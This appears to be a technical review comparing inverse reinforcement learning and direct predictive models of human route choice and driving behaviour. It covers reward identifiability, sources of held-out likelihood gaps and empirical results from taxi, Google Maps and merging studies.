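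In the three-route network, two thirds of drivers at A head for J, and half of those go north. Setting V to zero everywhere gives the road to J a reward of log(2/3) = −0.41, the direct road −1.10, and each road beyond J −0.69. Setting V(A) to −3.90 and V(J) to −2.31 changes these rewards to −2, −5 and −3, the rewards of a driver who cares only about minutes. The planner makes the same predictions from either set. The same formula also produces the junction penalty. If drivers split evenly at A, setting V(A) to −4.31 and V(J) to −2.31 lowers the reward of the road to J from −2 to −2.69 and leaves the other roads with their minutes-only rewards.

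Maximum-likelihood IRL with an unrestricted reward fits the training trips exactly as well as unrestricted behavior cloning on the same states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states this as "behavior cloning solves the relaxed problem", where the relaxed problem is fitting a reward without restrictions. Setting r = log π, where π is the estimated policy, gives a reward that maximizes the likelihood. If both methods produce the same policy, they also score the same on held-out trips. A gap must therefore come from a restriction on one of the models, including a restriction on what it can observe, or from estimation error.

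### Many rewards with the same likelihood

For the same policy, the rewards given by any two choices of V differ by c(s) − γ E[c(s′)] for some function c of the state. Researchers call this kind of change potential-based shaping, after a method that adds rewards to speed up an agent's training. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except rescaling the reward can make the agent's policy suboptimal.

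Their result concerns planners that always choose the best action. In a single environment, even more rewards are consistent with such a planner's behavior, because a reward that is the same for every action makes every policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability* (2022) extends the result to all reward changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task. The ambiguity is smaller with a soft-optimal planner. Cao and colleagues show that only shaping remains in that case, and they explain this by counting. With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of nk numbers, but a policy has only n(k − 1) free probabilities. The remaining n numbers are the values of V.

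This count assumes the discount factor and the amount of noise are known. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) fixes the noise scale at one, because doubling the reward and the noise together leaves behavior unchanged. It also takes the discount factor as given, since estimating it from choices requires further assumptions.

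Economists select one of the many possible rewards by imposing a normalization, such as a reward of zero for doing nothing. In the three-route network, fixing the direct road at −5 and the north road at −3 gives the correct value of −2 for the road to J. Keeping the direct road at −5 but fixing the north road at zero gives −5 for the road to J and zero for the south road, which assigns all of the trip's negative reward to the road to J. The likelihood is the same in both cases, so the researcher can only choose between them by assumption.

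A win on held-out likelihood therefore doesn't show that a reward is the correct one, because every shaped version of it would have won by the same margin. A good fit also doesn't show that people were pursuing a goal. For example, drivers who toss a coin at every two-way junction are soft-optimal for a reward of −0.69 per junction, which could be misread as a mild dislike of junctions.

A reward-based model's win is more informative if its reward could easily have failed to fit the data. A reward with a single weight per minute for a whole city rules out most imaginable behavior, so it would be striking if such a model matched a well-trained neural network. Data from several environments can help identify a reward, but can also count against one. Cao and colleagues show that if two people's environments or discount factors differ enough, either no single reward fits both, or their shared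 reward is determined up to a constant. If the reward is unrestricted, data from a single environment can never show that no reward fits.

### Missing reward features

When both models receive the same inputs, the expected gap has a simple structure. Call the shortfall of the best possible model of a given kind, compared with the true action probabilities, its restriction loss. Call the further shortfall of the model that researchers actually fitted its estimation loss. Then

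gap = (restriction loss + estimation loss of the reward-based model) − (restriction loss + estimation loss of the direct model).

A flexible direct model has almost no restriction loss, so the restrictions on the reward-based model often account for much of the gap. The most familiar restriction is a short list of reward features.

Suppose the south road has a traffic light that drivers dislike as much as two extra minutes of travel. All three routes still take the same number of minutes, so a reward based only on minutes predicts one third for each, whatever weight it gives to a minute. The actual shares are 42% for the direct road, 42% for the north route and 16% for the south route. A cloned policy gains 0.08 per trip over the minutes-only model. Adding a term for the light to the reward closes the gap, and in this case the term describes something drivers really dislike.

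A separate reward for each road would close the likelihood gap just as well, but a reward that flexible can capture much besides preferences. In an example from Tran and colleagues, a commuter who avoids a tolled road may be sensitive to the price, or she may have to drop off a child by a deadline.

### A wrong planner or noise rule

A wrong planner lowers the likelihood only if the reward is too restricted to make up for it. The formula for r works with any discount factor, including zero. With an unrestricted reward, a researcher can therefore model a person who plans a whole route as someone who looks only at the next road, without lowering the likelihood. The fitted reward is still well defined in that case, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes, but it may differ from the person's actual reward.

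When the reward is restricted, part of the planner's error lowers the held-out likelihood. Suppose a two-minute advantage sends 88% of drivers to the faster road at a junction they know well, but only 62% at one they don't, and the two cases are equally common in the data. A model with one weight per minute and one noise scale will predict about 75% at both, which loses about 0.05 nats of log-likelihood per decision.

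Two easy repairs would each fit these two junctions perfectly. The first gives each junction its own weight, 1.0 per minute at the familiar one and 0.25 at the unfamiliar one, which would mean that drivers care four times as much about a minute in places they know. The second lets the noise scale vary from link to link, as in the nested recursive logit, and attributes the same difference to less precise choices at the unfamiliar junction. The repairs differ in what they imply about the drivers, and probably in what they predict would happen if the city put up signs with travel times at the unfamiliar junction.

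Assuming the wrong overall noise level doesn't change the likelihood if the reward's scale is free. If people are twice as noisy as the planner assumes, the fitted reward is half as large and the predictions stay the same. The error matters when a researcher interprets the size of the reward as the strength of a preference, or compares it between groups that may differ in noise.

### Missing memory

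A soft-optimal policy can't use earlier actions to predict the next one, while a sequence model can, as in Laidlaw and Dragan's commuter example. The rationalization theorem assumes that both models use the same states, so it doesn't cover this comparison.

How much this matters depends on what the state leaves out. In *TrajGAIL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues examined all of one taxi driver's passenger searches that passed through a particular location at 10 in the morning. From there, the driver could move to any of eight neighboring regions. How often the driver chose each region varied a lot depending on where the driver had come from. A model whose state is the location and the time has to average over these cases.

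The theorem would apply again if the state included the history, but Zhang and colleagues consider this impractical. They use a transformer for both the policy and the reward, so the reward for a direction depends on the whole search so far. They report better accuracy than models without memory on taxi searches and public transit trips.

A history-dependent reward can be hard to interpret. If a driver who came from the north rarely turns back north, the reward will give that turn a low value. But she may have seen that there were no passengers there, in which case the history changed what she knew and left her preferences the same. A model that represents the driver's beliefs about where passengers are could use the same reward regardless of history, but its planning problem would be harder.

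### Pooling people who differ

In a hypothetical commute with two equally long routes, half of the drivers always take route A and half always take route B. A reward-based model with one reward for all drivers and no memory of earlier trips can do no better than give each route a probability of one half. Its score is log(1/2), or −0.693 nats per trip (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). A predictor that is given each driver's earlier trip, and has learned that drivers never switch, gives the correct route a probability of one, so it scores zero and the gap is 0.693 nats per trip.

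The pooled reward is the same for both routes, which matches the population's traffic but not the behavior of any individual driver. Fitting a reward to each driver closes the gap. If a driver's reward for route A is 5 higher than for route B, the model gives route A a probability of 99.3% and loses 0.007 nats per trip. A larger difference reduces the loss further, but never to zero, because a soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability.

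One earlier trip alone wouldn't justify such an extreme reward. The model also has to learn from other drivers that people here stick to one route. Economists do this with a mixed logit model, which draws each person's reward from a population distribution and uses the person's own choices to infer where in it they fall. Here the distribution would have two groups, and one trip would be enough to place a driver in one of them.

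The size of the gap depends on how many trips the data link to each driver. On a new driver's first trip, nobody can tell which group the driver belongs to, so even the best predictor scores −0.693. Over a driver's first ten trips, the pooled model loses 6.93 nats and the predictor with memory loses 0.693, a gap of 0.62 per trip. If the records don't identify drivers, or each driver appears only once, the gap disappears, even though the drivers' behavior is unchanged.

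Another alternative to individual rewards is to give everyone the same reward, include memory of the previous route in the state, and add a bonus for repeating that route. Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution instead assumes that a person first settles on a whole policy, with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, and then keeps to it. The model starts with this distribution and updates it as it observes the person's actions. In the two-habit example, the shared reward would be the same for both routes. If the initial distribution favors policies that rarely randomize, one trip by route A makes route A the likely choice the next day.

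The gap therefore doesn't show whether these drivers prefer different routes, enjoy repeating their choices, or have habits that reflect no preference. Each of these three explanations can predict ordinary commutes almost perfectly. Their predictions differ if, say, a month of roadworks forces the route A drivers onto route B. Drivers with a lasting preference for route A should go back to it afterwards, whereas drivers with a bonus for repetition should stay on route B.

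Tran and colleagues add that people can differ in their beliefs, in the options open to them, or in how noisy their choices are. A driver who always takes route B may have no toll tag for route A, or may not know that route A exists. Fitting a reward to each driver attributes all these differences to taste.

### Different inputs

An extra input can raise the expected score by at most the information it carries about the action, given everything the model already observes. In the two-habit example, the earlier trip carries 0.693 nats. A gap caused by unequal inputs would exist even if the planner and the reward were otherwise perfect.

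A gap can also arise when both models have the same inputs but only one can use them freely. If a cloned policy can depend on the destination in any way, the theorem requires a reward that can do so too. A model that gives each link the same reward for all destinations, like the recursive logit, can therefore have a lower likelihood than the cloned policy, even with a separate parameter for every link.

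Some regularities in the data come from the recording system. Tran and colleagues point out that GPS errors are not random choices by drivers, but a direct model learns from the record and can't separate the errors from the choices. If the software that matches GPS points to roads places every car in a tunnel on the street above it, a neural network will learn to predict the street, and it will score well because the held-out trips contain the same error. A model with a reward based on travel time would correctly predict the tunnel and get a lower likelihood as a result. It is better to model the recording process separately, so that several possible routes can lie behind one GPS trace.

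### Optimization and sample error

A reward-based model can also have a lower held-out likelihood because its fitting procedure doesn't find the best reward, or doesn't compute the right policy from it. Some methods approximate the soft Bellman recursion instead of solving it at each step. Sanghvi and colleagues describe one from economics, the conditional choice probability method. It first estimates people's policy from the data, then computes each state's value assuming that future choices follow that estimate. Errors in the estimated policy carry over into the values.

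Suppose a researcher has the correct reward for the three-route network but has recorded only four drivers at J, three of whom went north. The estimated policy at J is then 75% north, and the value of J under this policy is −2.44 instead of −2.31. The model predicts that 64% of drivers at A will head for J, rather than the correct 67%. This lowers the average log-likelihood by only about 0.002 per decision, but a large network has many such values, and the errors can add up along a route. Repeating the procedure with the improved policy reduces these errors. According to Sanghvi and colleagues, the repeated version converges to the exact solution if the first estimate is close enough.

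Sample error is usually the larger problem for direct models. Estimating the probabilities of k possible turns from n visits to a junction adds about (k − 1)/(2n) nats per decision to the held-out loss on average, once n is reasonably large. With three turns and 50 visits per junction, that is 0.02 nats. A reward with a few weights for the whole city is fitted to data from all junctions, so its estimation loss is close to zero. If its restriction loss is 0.01 nats per decision, the reward-based model's total loss is 0.01 lower than the direct model's at 50 visits per junction, equal at 100, and 0.005 higher at 200.

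Neither the drivers nor the reward changed between the win and the loss, so a win on a small data set may result only from having fewer parameters. Any other simple model with a similar restriction loss, even one without a reward, would have had the same advantage. Neural networks share information between similar junctions, so their loss doesn't follow this formula, but the same trade-off applies to them.

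### Whether log π explains anything

One could object that a reward of the form log π explains nothing, so it doesn't belong in an argument about rewards. Suppose roadworks slow the south road and 73% of drivers at J go north. This reward gives the north road −0.31 and the south road −1.31, which are only the logarithms of the two frequencies. Planning has no role either, because V is zero everywhere and so no state is better than another.

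This description of log π is fair, but the theorem requires only a reward that fits. The objection also supports the conclusion about wins, because if log π fits perfectly and explains nothing, a perfect fit isn't enough to make a reward an explanation.

Used as a reward, log π also carries information about the true reward. If people are soft-optimal, the difference in total expected reward between any two policies is the same under log π as under the true reward, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay fixed. Both van der Laan and colleagues and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* prove this. In the roadworks example, the frequencies alone are enough to compute that, under log π, sending every driver at J north scores exactly 1.0 higher than sending every driver south. This equals the true reward lost to the two-minute delay, at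 0.5 per minute.

The result also holds for replanning when some actions are no longer available, as after a road closure, because shaping doesn't change the choice among the remaining actions. But it holds only if the drivers are soft-optimal. If the 73% and 27% come from fixed habits, log π still gives a difference of 1.0, but that difference reflects how many drivers have each habit, not how much anyone minds a delay.

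log π is harder to apply to a new road, because there is no frequency to take the logarithm of. A reward of −0.5 per minute covers the new road because it ties the rewards of all roads to one number, which is also why it can be wrong about any of them. Cao and colleagues find a similar limitation for trips of fixed length, where there may be no reward that produces a given policy if the reward can't change over time.

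The individual rewards in the two-habit example are much like log π in this respect. Saying that a driver values route A 5 more than route B only restates that he always takes route A. The 5 would begin to explain his choice if it came from a feature of route A, such as a lower toll or fewer traffic lights, that also predicted his routes on other trips.

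## Whether direct models win in route choice, and on how much data

The best-known early comparison of route models on taxi trips, by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, reported log probabilities for only two models. Both were reward-based planners, so the advantage of 1.06 per path doesn't show how either compares with a direct model. Later studies that included direct models had conflicting results. Recurrent networks predicted taxi routes in Porto and Shanghai far better than IRL did, on data sets of hundreds of thousands to millions of trips. On a Shanghai data set of at most 10,000 trips, a policy trained with a learned reward did better than behavior cloning. The two studies also gave their models different information.

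### Recurrent networks against IRL

In *Modeling Trajectories with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2017) used records from 442 taxis in Porto and 13,650 in Shanghai. They kept the trips with a passenger on board, matched the GPS points to the road network, and took a small and a large area of each city. The four data sets range from 6,117 road segments and 486,268 trips (small Porto) to 60,200 segments and 3.7 million trips (large Shanghai). They trained each model on 80% of the trips, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the other 10%.

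The simplest direct models were Markov chains, which count how often drivers on a given road took each possible next road. For trips with a known destination, Wu and colleagues built a separate chain for every destination, which amounts to behavior cloning with a table of counts instead of a neural network. They also trained three recurrent networks. One was a standard network of the kind that predicts the next word in a sentence, and the other two used the road map to give probability only to roads connected to the current one. The reward-based models were Ziebart's maximum-entropy model and a Bayesian IRL model that Zheng and Ni developed for routing decisions.

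The table gives the average loss per trip in nats (the negative of the log-likelihood) when the destination is known. Lower is better.

| Area | Markov chain, first order | Bayesian IRL | Maximum-entropy IRL | Standard recurrent network | Best network with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto, small | 6.20 | 5.84 | 7.84 | 3.74 | 3.12 |
| Porto, large | 8.91 | – | 8.87 | 5.63 | 3.96 |
| Shanghai, small | 7.40 | 6.67 | 7.28 | 5.27 | 4.21 |
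| Shanghai, large | 7.38 | – | 6.59 | 5.67 | 3.96 |

In the small Porto area, the best recurrent network's loss was 2.72 nats per trip lower than Bayesian IRL's, so it assigned a typical trip about 15 times the probability. The gap in next-road accuracy looks much smaller, at 97.2% for the network and 95.5% for Bayesian IRL. In the large areas, the network's loss was lower than maximum-entropy IRL's by 4.91 nats in Porto and 2.63 in Shanghai. Bayesian IRL has no result there because its repeated planning was too slow on tens of thousands of roads.

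The maximum-entropy model had only 20 weights for the whole city, one for each road feature, so it could fit the data much less flexibly than the recurrent networks. The networks received no road features, but they learned a list of 400 to 600 numbers for every road and another list for every road as a destination. In the small Porto area, the first set of lists alone contains 2.4 million numbers. Wu and colleagues blame the maximum-entropy model's poor result on its small number of weights. A more flexible reward with the same planner might have closed much of the gap, but they didn't test one.

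They give a different reason for the Bayesian IRL result, which is that the model predicts the next road from only the current road and the destination, while a recurrent network can use the whole trip so far. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in several other ways. Isolating the effect of memory would require a network that learns the same kind of lists for roads and destinations but does not use the earlier part of the trip.

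Without a destination, extending the Markov chain's memory from one road to three cut the loss in the small Porto area from 8.32 to 7.75. With the destination known, the same extension changed the loss from 6.20 to 6.21. Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to sparse data, since each destination's chain uses only the trips that ended there. Earlier roads may also be useful mostly because they indicate where the driver is going, so they would add little once the destination is known.

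The road map made a large difference too. In the large Shanghai area without a destination, the standard network predicted the next road correctly more often than the first-order chain (87.0% against 85.6%), yet its loss was much higher (11.52 against 9.22). It gave probability to roads the driver couldn't reach from the current one.

Wu and colleagues proved that a network needs to be larger in a larger city to avoid this. Suppose k of the city's N roads are reachable from the current one, and the network should put less than ε of its probability on all the others. Then its last layer needs at least

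[log((1/ε − 1)(N/k − 1)) / (2w)]²

hidden units, where w is the length of the longest weight vector in the output layer. With ε = 1%, k = 3 and w = 1, this is about 39 units for the small Shanghai area and 53 for the large one. It is only a minimum, and in practice the standard network needed far more. On Shanghai data, its loss fell from 19.90 with 50 hidden units to 5.27 with 400. In the large areas with known destinations, building in the map was worth another 1.7 nats per trip.

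### Cloning with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 trips

Wu and colleagues always trained on several hundred thousand trips or more, so their results don't show how much data a direct model needs to win. Zhao and Liang varied the number of training trips, on a much smaller network of 712 road links in Shanghai. Their records cover 10,609 taxis over six days in April 2015. After they removed short trips and trips that used the same link twice, 24,470 trips remained, ending at 664 different links. They divided these into five equal parts and tested on each part in turn, drawing 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training trips from the other four. They ran every experiment three times.

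Adversarial IRL (AIRL) did best on every metric, including the log score, but only slightly better than GAIL, the adversarial method that doesn't try to recover a reward. AIRL, GAIL and behavior cloning all did significantly better than recursive logit and two models that choose among a few candidate paths. Behavior cloning gave quite unstable results with small training sets. GAIL generated routes of steady quality, but its log-probability varied a lot between runs at every training size.

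Zhao and Liang then repeated the comparison with test trips to destinations that never occurred in the training trips. AIRL led again. It beat the older models with 100 training trips, improved with 1,000, and gained only slightly more with 10,000. Cloning did much worse than all the other models at 100 and 1,000 trips, but was about level with AIRL at 10,000. Recursive logit hardly changed with more data.

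Recursive logit is the only one of these models that truly plans, because it computes each link choice by solving for the value of continuing from that link to the destination. For new destinations on this network, behavior cloning apparently went from well behind recursive logit to ahead of it somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 trips. Zhao and Liang kept only trips of 15 links or more, so 10,000 trips contain at least 140,000 link choices.

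AIRL's lead over cloning in log score must come from smaller errors in estimation or optimization. The score for AIRL comes from its policy network, and the cloned policy has the same kind of network and the same inputs, so both can represent the same policies and have the same restriction loss. This fits the results on new destinations, where cloning caught up once it had enough trips. Zhao and Liang instead attribute the lead to AIRL's use of long-term rewards, because cloning treats each link choice as an independent example.

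AIRL's advantage may come partly from training on simulated trips. Its policy generates trips between randomly chosen origins and destinations, and the discriminator compares them with real ones. Each round uses 8,192 simulated samples, so the version with 100 real trips, which trained for 1,000 rounds, used about 8 million. Cloning learns only from the real trips. But GAIL also trains on simulated trips, and with 100 real ones it did poorly on new destinations, as cloning did. Simulated trips alone were therefore not enough, and AIRL's discriminator, which separates a reward from a correction for future value, may have helped. This is some evidence that a reward is useful when data are scarce, even if the final predictions come from a neural policy.

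All the neural policies also relied on shortest-path inputs that recursive logit lacked, such as the remaining distance to the destination. When Zhao and Liang retrained AIRL on 10,000 trips without these inputs, the edit distance between generated and real routes rose from 0.228 to 0.829 (where 1 is the worst), and the generated trips often looped without reaching the destination. Cloning, a direct model, therefore had the results of a shortest-path search at every step when it succeeded at 10,000 trips.

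The same inputs make AIRL's reward hard to read as a set of preferences. Zhao and Liang analyzed it with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, and found that the remaining distance had by far the largest average effect. Drivers do prefer shorter routes, but a bonus for every meter a link brings the driver closer to the destination doesn't express that preference, because it adds up to the same total on every route between the same two points. The bonus is a form of potential-based shaping, so it wouldn't affect a planner that solved the recursion without discounting, and it only helps a model that doesn't work out where each road leads.

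The test on new destinations was also milder than it might seem. The neural models are never given a destination's identity, only quantities like the remaining distance, which can be calculated for any link on the map. With 100 training trips, at least 564 of the 664 destinations are missing from the training data even in the ordinary test. The two tests differ mainly at 10,000 trips, when the average destination in the ordinary test has about 15 training trips. Tran and colleagues add that good predictions for new destinations don't prove that the reward would be the same in another city or under a different transport policy.

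Recursive logit lost to the neural models for a different reason than cloning did poorly on small samples. Recursive logit's scores barely improved between 100 and 10,000 trips, so it had already learned nearly everything its few weights could express. Zhao and Liang's two candidate-path models offer a limited test of whether the linear reward caused the loss. They take the same inputs, but one has a linear utility and the other a neural network, and they performed about equally well. However, their short lists of candidate routes may have left the neural network little to improve.

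### Google Maps and its missing direct model

A more direct check would keep the planner and replace the linear reward with a neural network. Zhao and Liang didn't do this, noting that the fast way of solving recursive logit, as a system of linear equations, is generally incompatible with nonlinear models. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, with about 110 million training routes and a road graph of 200 million states.

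The old method searched for the route with the lowest predicted travel time plus some hand-designed penalties, and its best route exactly matched the driver's route on 42.8% of car trips worldwide. The main result is that the learned reward raised this match rate to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, the relative gain was 24%.

The comparison includes no behavior cloning or sequence model. Its baselines are travel time, travel time with penalties, and several older IRL methods, all of which plan routes. Barnes and colleagues left out direct models because of the computation they require. A learned policy has to cover every pair of position and destination, and it would have to run at every step of every route a user requests. With a reward model, they can compute every road's reward once, store it, and find the best route with a fast graph search.

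These are good reasons for a navigation company to prefer a reward, and they would hold even if a direct model predicted drivers better. The 16 to 24% gain shows that a learned reward can beat a hand-designed one, but not whether a direct model would have done better still.

Barnes and colleagues did compare different rewards and planners on the same trips, in nine metropolitan areas. The planners differ in how long they assume the driver chooses softly, with better routes more probable, before following the best remaining route exactly. The soft phase lasts one step in Bayesian IRL and the whole trip in maximum-entropy IRL. Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), which they introduced, can use any number of steps in between. The table shows the loss per car trip, again in nats.

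| Reward | Bayesian IRL | Maximum-entropy IRL | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.93 | 4.44 | 3.93 |
| Neural network | 3.62 | 3.73 | 3.59 |
| Neural network plus sparse linear reward | 2.97 | 2.89 | 2.88 |

Under the maximum-entropy planner, replacing the linear reward with the most flexible one reduced the loss by 1.55 nats, which makes a typical trip 4.7 times as probable. With the most flexible reward, the choice among the three planners changed the loss by only 0.09 nats. On these data, restricting the reward to a linear form therefore affected the loss much more than the choice of planner did. Wu and colleagues' maximum-entropy model had only 20 weights, so its restricted reward probably lowered its likelihood substantially too, though nobody has measured by how much on the Porto and Shanghai trips.

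A model can match more routes exactly and still have a much higher loss. With the maximum-entropy planner, the sparse linear reward on its own matched 49.2% of routes exactly, compared with 45.4% for the neural network, but its loss was 26.7 nats per trip, compared with 3.7. It must have assigned almost no probability to some of the routes people took.

Barnes and colleagues also found a clear case of a flexible reward compensating for an error in the data. The map wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The planner therefore avoided a road that drivers used. A sparse reward with 360 million parameters learned to give the gated segment a large positive value, which canceled the error. This improved the predictions, but the large value is not evidence that drivers prefer roads with gates.

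Barnes and colleagues used trips recorded in active navigation mode, so the drivers were getting directions as they drove, and Google's software partly determined some of their choices. Tran and colleagues similarly argue that a platform helps select these routes, which may not reflect the preferences of the wider population. A direct model trained on these trips might do well by learning how the software picks routes, and a reward fitted to them would include some of the software's penalties.

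### RoutesFormer and a new comparison in Seoul

Sequence models such as RoutesFormer (Qiu et al., 2024) succeeded Wu's recurrent networks. In *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026) report that these models improve predictions by using dependencies between distant parts of a trip, and they call learned route models as a group strong baselines. But their experiments include neither RoutesFormer nor behavior cloning, so they don't test a modern sequence model against a planner.

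Their new model is closer to a reward-based model. A neural network estimates the cost of each road in the city for a particular driver on a particular trip, and a standard algorithm finds the lowest-cost route. Training is difficult because a small change in costs usually leaves this route unchanged but occasionally switches it to a completely different one. Kim and colleagues therefore compare the lowest-cost routes under the current costs and under slightly altered ones, which gives an approximate direction for improving the costs.

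Kim and colleagues used 131,792 car trips in three districts of Seoul and trained on 80% of them. Their main measure is overlap, the number of road links that the predicted and real routes share divided by the number that appear in either. Their new model reached 0.666. The best rival, a neural model that chooses among ten candidate paths, reached 0.533, while AIRL reached 0.445 and recursive logit 0.422. They reported no likelihoods, and they describe their method as a way to reproduce routes, not to estimate route probabilities.

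AIRL's result is surprising, because in Shanghai it had beaten the candidate-path models. Its inputs may be part of the explanation. In Seoul it received the remaining distance to the destination and the departure time, but in Shanghai it also had the turns and road types along the shortest path. The scoring favored AIRL and recursive logit. For these models, Kim and colleagues generated 30 routes and kept the one closest to the real route, while for the candidate-path models they averaged the overlap over all candidates, weighted by probability. AIRL still came out behind, so its lead in Shanghai may not carry over to other cities or implementations.

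Unlike its rivals, the new model also received each driver's speed and acceleration patterns from earlier trips and the land use around both ends of the trip. These inputs don't seem to explain its lead, since removing the driver information lowered the overlap only from 0.666 to 0.660, and removing the trip information lowered it only to 0.658. Without the data on roads and traffic, the overlap was still 0.641.

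Removing one penalty from the training objective had a much larger effect. The penalty keeps the estimated costs close to observed travel times, and without it the overlap fell to 0.505, below both candidate-path models. Because the penalty also supplies travel-time information, the small effect of removing the traffic inputs doesn't mean travel times were unimportant. Driver information mattered somewhat more on a subset of trips for which drivers had taken many different routes between the same two places. Removing it there lowered the overlap from 0.835 to 0.801.

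### How much depends on data and inputs

The number of training trips per destination explains much of how well the simplest direct models do. In Wu and colleagues' data, the small Porto area averaged 64 trips per destination, and the table of counts beat the 20-weight maximum-entropy model there by 1.64 nats. The large Porto area averaged 17, and the table lost by 0.04 nats. In Shanghai, with averages of 75 and 49, the table lost by 0.12 and 0.79 nats. In both cities the table did relatively better where it had more trips per destination, as expected of a model that learns each destination separately. The areas also differ in size and road layout, so the pattern isn't conclusive.

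The recurrent networks didn't have this problem. In the large Porto area, with the same 17 trips per destination, the best network beat the table of counts by nearly 5 nats. It could learn from trips to nearby destinations, and in Wu and colleagues' plot of what one of their networks had learned about destinations, roads close together in the city tended to appear close together. The network that shared its weights more widely also did slightly better in that area than the other map-aware network. So no fixed number of trips is enough for direct models in general. A table of counts barely matched a very simple reward with about 690,000 training trips, while Zhao and Liang's cloned policy, which had shortest-path inputs, matched AIRL with 10,000 on a much smaller road network.

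Trip counts can also make a data set look larger than it is. Tran and colleagues recommend measuring data in units that are scarce and independent, such as travelers, days, destinations or cities. By that standard, 10,000 taxi trips from one company over six days may be a small sample, since the same driver can appear in both the training and the test trips. Barnes and colleagues split their trips by date, which tests predictions for later days, but none of these studies tested a direct model in a city where it had not been trained.

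The benefit of some inputs can also be measured in nats. For the best network in the small Porto area, knowing the destination reduced the loss by 3.86 nats per trip, from 6.98 to 3.12. Adding the map to the standard network reduced the loss by 0.6 to 1.7 nats, depending on the area. Zhao and Liang tested the benefit of knowing the driver by giving AIRL a learned description of each of the 50 taxis with the most trips. This raised its average log-probability by 0.34 nats, from −4.21 to −3.87. These numbers are only a rough guide because trip lengths and cities differ, but they are large enough to affect which model wins.

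Unequal inputs can't explain all of the direct models' advantage, however. Bayesian IRL had the destination and the road map, and it still lost to the best recurrent network by about 2.5 nats or more in both small areas, with hundreds of thousands of training trips. This result is the strongest evidence that direct models win in route choice when data are plentiful. It is unclear how much of the gap is due to the network's memory and how much to a reward that was still too restrictive. Barnes and colleagues gained 1.55 nats from a more flexible reward, which suggests that the reward's share could be large.

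An experiment could now settle this question. It would give a planner with a flexible reward, like the one in Google Maps, and a sequence model the same road map and inputs, train them on anything from 100 trips to several million, and score both on the same held-out trips. Including a memoryless network would separate the benefit of history from the benefit of flexibility. On present evidence, the planner would probably win with a few hundred trips. With millions of trips, the sequence model would be more likely to win, but its lead might be much smaller than the 2.6 to 4.9 nats by which Wu's networks beat a reward with 20 weights.

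## Whether the better predictor of driving is the more useful model

For route choice, Wu and colleagues scored recurrent networks and IRL by likelihood on the same held-out taxi trips. There seems to be no similar comparison for driving itself (steering, braking and merging among other cars). IRL studies and neural-network studies mostly differ in which data they use, how much of it they use and how they score the models. Some researchers have let a robot plan or practice with different models of people, and the model that resembled people more closely didn't always help the robot more.

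### Small IRL studies and large direct models

The IRL studies are small. *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2018) used 134 merges onto a Californian highway from the NGSIM data set, 80 for training and 54 for testing. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) used pairs of cars at a roundabout from the INTERACTION data set, 150 for training and 83 for testing. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) learned a reward from 35 trajectories. It plots the log-likelihood of the human trajectories during training, but maximum-entropy IRL maximizes that quantity, so a rising curve mostly shows that the fitting works. For accuracy, it uses its own measure,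 "human likeness", which is how close the predictions are to what the driver did.

Direct models of traffic usually learn from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, whose training set has about 500,000 scenarios of nine seconds each, or 52 days of driving. In route choice, the number of trips strongly affected which kind of model did better. A reward with a handful of weights has the advantage when fitted to 80 merges, as does a transformer when fitted to half a million scenes.

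Likelihoods from the two literatures would be hard to compare even on the same data. A car's path is continuous, so a model has to divide up the possible paths before it can assign them probabilities. The 2020 study with 35 trajectories assigns probabilities to a set of candidate trajectories. SMART, a widely used transformer that predicts traffic much as a language model predicts words, assigns them to a vocabulary of half-second movements. The two log scores therefore refer to different sets of possible trips. Any model that outputs positions can report a displacement error, so that is often the only common measure, even though a path that no driver would take can still score well on it.

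### A planner with two drivers in it

A reward-based model of merging has to account for both drivers' plans, because the best move for one depends on what the other will do. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) represents this with levels of reasoning. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects and maximizes immediate reward. A level-1 driver responds to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver responds to a level-1 driver, and so on. Above level 0, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λQ), where λ controls how reliably the driver picks the best action. Q assumes the best continuation, as in the older type of planner from the three-route network. Nobody can observe a driver's level, so the method starts with equal probabilities for all levels and updates them after every action.

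Tian and colleagues compared this with two other IRL methods on forced merges from the INTERACTION dataset. All three methods use the same reward features (progress, comfort and safety) but model the interaction differently. The first comparison method assumes that every driver reasons one level deep. The second fits each driver separately, as someone responding to the path the other car actually took.

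The method with inferred levels gave the 30 training interactions the highest likelihood. On the 15 test interactions, it predicted whether drivers would yield with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for the one-level method and 60% for the third method. The average distance between its simulated trajectories and the real ones was 10.86, compared with 17.38 and 24.02. The third method did worst even though it was given the other driver's real path.

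Tian and colleagues report no likelihood for the test interactions, and the training figures may overstate how well their method fits. Its objective averages the log-likelihood under each level, weighted by the probability of that level *after* the whole interaction. If the data make one of two levels certain, this average leaves out the penalty for not knowing the level in advance, which is log 2, or 0.69 nats per driver. The rival methods fix the interaction model beforehand, so they don't get this advantage. The test results don't have this problem, but they cover only 15 interactions.

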